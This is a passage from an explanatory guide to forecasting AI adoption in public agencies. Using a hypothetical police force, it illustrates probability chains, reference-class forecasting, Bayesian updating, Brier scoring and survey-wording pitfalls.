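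Changes in survey wording can also make an interval look shorter than it is. In November 2025, the US Census Bureau changed its question from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025 under the old question, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports 18% around the end of the year under the new one. Treating the two figures as one series would give an interval of less than three years, but much of that speed would come from the new wording.

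Eastmere's forecaster gives a 50% chance to a ten-year interval, 30% to six years and 20% to three. Weighting the chances in the last column of the first table by these probabilities gives a 42% chance that Eastmere buys the tool in time. Using the average interval of 7.4 years instead would give only 33%, because a short interval raises the chance much more than a long one lowers it.

### How far to trust an agency's plans

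If Eastmere had published a plan to buy the tool by 2029, its chance would be higher, but not 100%. The police departments in Colton's surveys achieved only half of their predicted growth in computer use. They also planned to add 1,116 computer applications but added 706, or 63% as many. Some of the 706 were probably unplanned, so the share of planned applications that departments added may have been lower than 63%.

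Recent plans for AI have been more accurate over shorter periods. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (Highfill and Samuels) compared American businesses' expectations with their actual use six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then faster, and recently close to expectations. TechInformed reports that in the third quarter of 2023 businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. It also reports that in late 2025 over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, found that expected use began to rise faster about six months before actual use did, so plans are a useful early sign of faster adoption.

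A chance between a half and two-thirds would therefore be a reasonable starting point for a three-year plan to buy something unfamiliar. The discount should be much smaller for a signed contract for delivery within six months. Eastmere has published no plan, so the forecaster keeps the 42% estimate.

### From buying the tool to closing the case

The forecaster now works through Colton's four levels of effect. Each probability assumes that the force has already reached the level before.

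| Level | Chance, given the level before | Running chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eastmere has the tool by the end of 2029 | – | 42% |
| The tool works | 80% | 34% |
| It improves information | 70% | 23% |
| It improves service | 50% | 12% |
| It shifts power, so that software closes a fifth of theft reports | 30% | 4% |

The 30% in the last row applies only to a force whose service has already improved. A guess for police forces in general would already allow for tools that nobody buys or that do not work, so a forecaster who used it here would count those possibilities twice.

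The chain is still too strict for this question because power can shift without better service, as it did when Robodebt moved decisions to software and made the service worse. Suppose a tool that works but doesn't improve service still has a 10% chance of gaining the power to close cases, perhaps because it saves money. That raises the overall chance from 4% to about 6%. If the interval were certainly ten years, the chance would be 3%, and if it were certainly three years, 12%. Even for a force that already has the tool, the chance is only about 14%, so most of the uncertainty is about what happens after the purchase.

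Surveys suggest that such doubts are realistic. Gallup found in May 2026 that about two-thirds of American employees thought AI had improved their productivity, while 14% of those in organisations that had introduced it strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of the firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Both figures show how often use stays shallow, though neither measures the chance that software takes over a decision. The forecaster could also check how strongly managers at Eastmere support AI. Makridis reports that in public organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of staff use it frequently where managers support it strongly and 37% where they do not. Support may not cause the whole gap, since keen staff may also have keen managers.

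### Starting from past cases

So far the forecaster has imagined the steps by which Eastmere might change. Psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the inside view, and found that it tends to make people too optimistic about their projects. Reference-class forecasting starts with the outside view, meaning what happened in similar cases. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, gives three steps:

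1. Choose a class of similar past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable.
2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Kahneman once worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that it would take 18 to 30 months. Then somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on and finished in eight years. The expert had known this record but had not used it for the first estimate.

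Flyvbjerg applied the method to transport projects. Forecasts of railway costs had been wrong by an average of 44.7% and had not become more accurate in 70 years. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

Flyvbjerg says that choosing a reference class is harder when a technology is new and unfamiliar, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. He adds that most projects use well-known technology and are new only to the organisation. That is true of buying a patrol car, but not of giving an AI agent authority over crime reports. Past cases are still a good guide to the familiar parts of the job, such as budgets, staff and law, but a weaker guide to what an agent can do.

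A forecaster can allow for this by giving some weight to the possibility that past cases are a poor guide. Suppose one comparable purchase in ten led to fast transformation, and there is a 75% chance that this record still applies to AI agents. If it does not, the chance of fast transformation might be 30%. The combined estimate is 15% (0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30%), close to the 14% from the chain of levels. Both estimates use invented figures. With real ones, a large gap between the two would be a reason to recheck both.

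### Updating when evidence arrives

Suppose Eastmere buys the tool in early 2028. The forecaster now gives a 60% probability to absorption in the force's handling of theft reports, 25% to slow reorganisation and 15% to fast transformation. Fast transformation would lead to a yes on the original question nine times in ten, and the other two patterns hardly ever would, so the probability of a yes is about 14%.

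A year later Eastmere cuts a quarter of the posts in the team that records crimes. The forecaster had written down beforehand that this would happen in 20% of absorptions, 40% of slow reorganisations and 60% of fast transformations. Using Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 100%. The products are 12, 10 and 9, and dividing each by their total of 31 gives 39%, 32% and 29%.

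In early 2030 the force drops its rule that a sergeant must sign off on every closed theft report. The likelihoods for this change are 5%, 15% and 40%.

| Pattern | At purchase | Likelihood of cutting the posts | After the cut | Likelihood of dropping the sign-off | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 60% | 0.2 | 39% | 0.05 | 11% |
| Slow reorganisation | 25% | 0.4 | 32% | 0.15 | 26% |
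| Fast transformation | 15% | 0.6 | 29% | 0.4 | 63% |

The answer to the original question rises from 14% to 26% and then to 57%.

If Eastmere had kept all the posts, the likelihoods would have been 80%, 60% and 40%, and the probability of fast transformation would have fallen from 15% to about 9%. Before the news, the forecaster gives the cut a 31% probability, so the estimate for fast transformation has about a seven in ten chance of falling a little and a three in ten chance of rising a lot. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel out. A good forecast of an unlikely event will therefore often drift down for years, and this drift does not mean that the starting figure was too high.

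#### Two signs with one cause

Suppose the force's accounts then show that the pay bill for the crime-recording team fell by a fifth. The estimate for fast transformation should stay at 29%, because a pay bill almost always falls when a team loses a quarter of its posts, whichever pattern the force is following. A forecaster who treated the lower pay bill as fresh evidence, and reused the likelihoods for the job cuts, would wrongly raise the estimate to 46%.

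Partial overlap is harder to spot. With fewer staff to check reports, Eastmere might have dropped the sergeant's sign-off just to save time. The forecaster should ask how likely the change was under each pattern, given that the force had already cut the posts. If those likelihoods are 15%, 20% and 45% instead of 5%, 15% and 40%, the probability of fast transformation ends at 52% instead of 63%. A budget crisis, a new chief or a software update can set off several indicators at once, so it helps to write down possible common causes before the figures arrive.

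### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score measures how far a forecast was from what happened. For yes-or-no questions, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) uses the version 2(1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

If the answer for Eastmere is no, the original 6% forecast scores about 0.01. If it is yes, the original forecast scores 1.77 and the final 57% forecast scores 0.37. Tournaments average the score over every day a question is open. If the answer were yes, the revised forecasts would average about 1.0, twice as bad as saying 50% throughout. Unlikely things sometimes happen, so this would not mean that the forecaster did badly. If six of 100 forces like Eastmere ended up with a yes, a constant forecast of 6% would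 average 0.11 across all 100, against 0.5 for a constant 50%.

A forecaster could do better still by giving different forces different probabilities. Suppose somebody gives 50% to eight of the 100 forces and 2% to the other 92, and the event happens in four of the eight and two of the 92. The average score falls to about 0.08. Both forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as their forecasts imply, but the second knows more about individual forces.

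One question about one force is therefore weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Dated questions about many agencies, some due within a year, would let readers judge that skill sooner. Forecasts of AI capability are already checked this way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared forecasts with results on several tests and found that the median forecast was mostly close, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skill.

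### How often to revise

Atanasov and colleagues analysed over 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first estimate or make rare, large changes to it.

Small revisions are partly a sign of a good first estimate, which gave the forecasters who made them their advantage. Someone whose first estimate was poor would not gain much by copying the habit. But training does help. The researchers' article in Scientific American describes an experiment in which about half of the forecasters, chosen at random, received an hour of instruction. The trained forecasters went on to make smaller, more frequent revisions and were more accurate.

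The tournament's seasons lasted nine or ten months, and news about Eastmere's theft reports will arrive much more slowly than news about a war. It makes sense to revise the forecast whenever the force publishes new figures, and at least once a quarter, because each quarter without a change leaves less time for one to happen. The jump from 26% to 57% after a single rule change is large by good forecasters' standards, which is a reason to check the likelihoods again before publishing the new figure.

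### Common errors

Many forecasters use too small a reference class. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) points out that a class limited to extremely similar cases may be too small to be informative and can bias the forecast. If one of six past cases led to fast transformation, the base rate is 17%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. With ten of 60 cases, the base rate is the same and the interval narrows to about 9% to 28%. Adding tax offices and courts to a class of police forces may therefore improve the forecast, even though the cases are less similar.

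Another error is to give one date for all agencies. If adoption takes ten years to rise from 10% to 90% and stands at 10% in 2026, half of all forces have the tool by the end of 2031, but a tenth still lack it in 2036. Adoption also varies with size and type of work. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of American firms used AI, but 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance did. A forecast should give the share of agencies expected to adopt by each date, and treat a large force with modern records separately from a small one that still uses paper.

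Some forecasting questions can never be settled, usually because their terms are too loose. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are "using, piloting or evaluating" AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. Under that wording, a centre might count because a supervisor once watched a demonstration. Wording matters even when a survey asks only about use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* explains that a European survey asks firms about eight specific AI technologies while the American one asks a single general question, and that the American survey finds more adoption when it asks in more detail.

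One forecast question that could be settled is whether at least a fifth of 911 centres will have software in 2029 that handles entire non-emergency calls without a human call-taker. The forecaster would also state in advance how to resolve the question if the survey used to settle it is discontinued or reworded.
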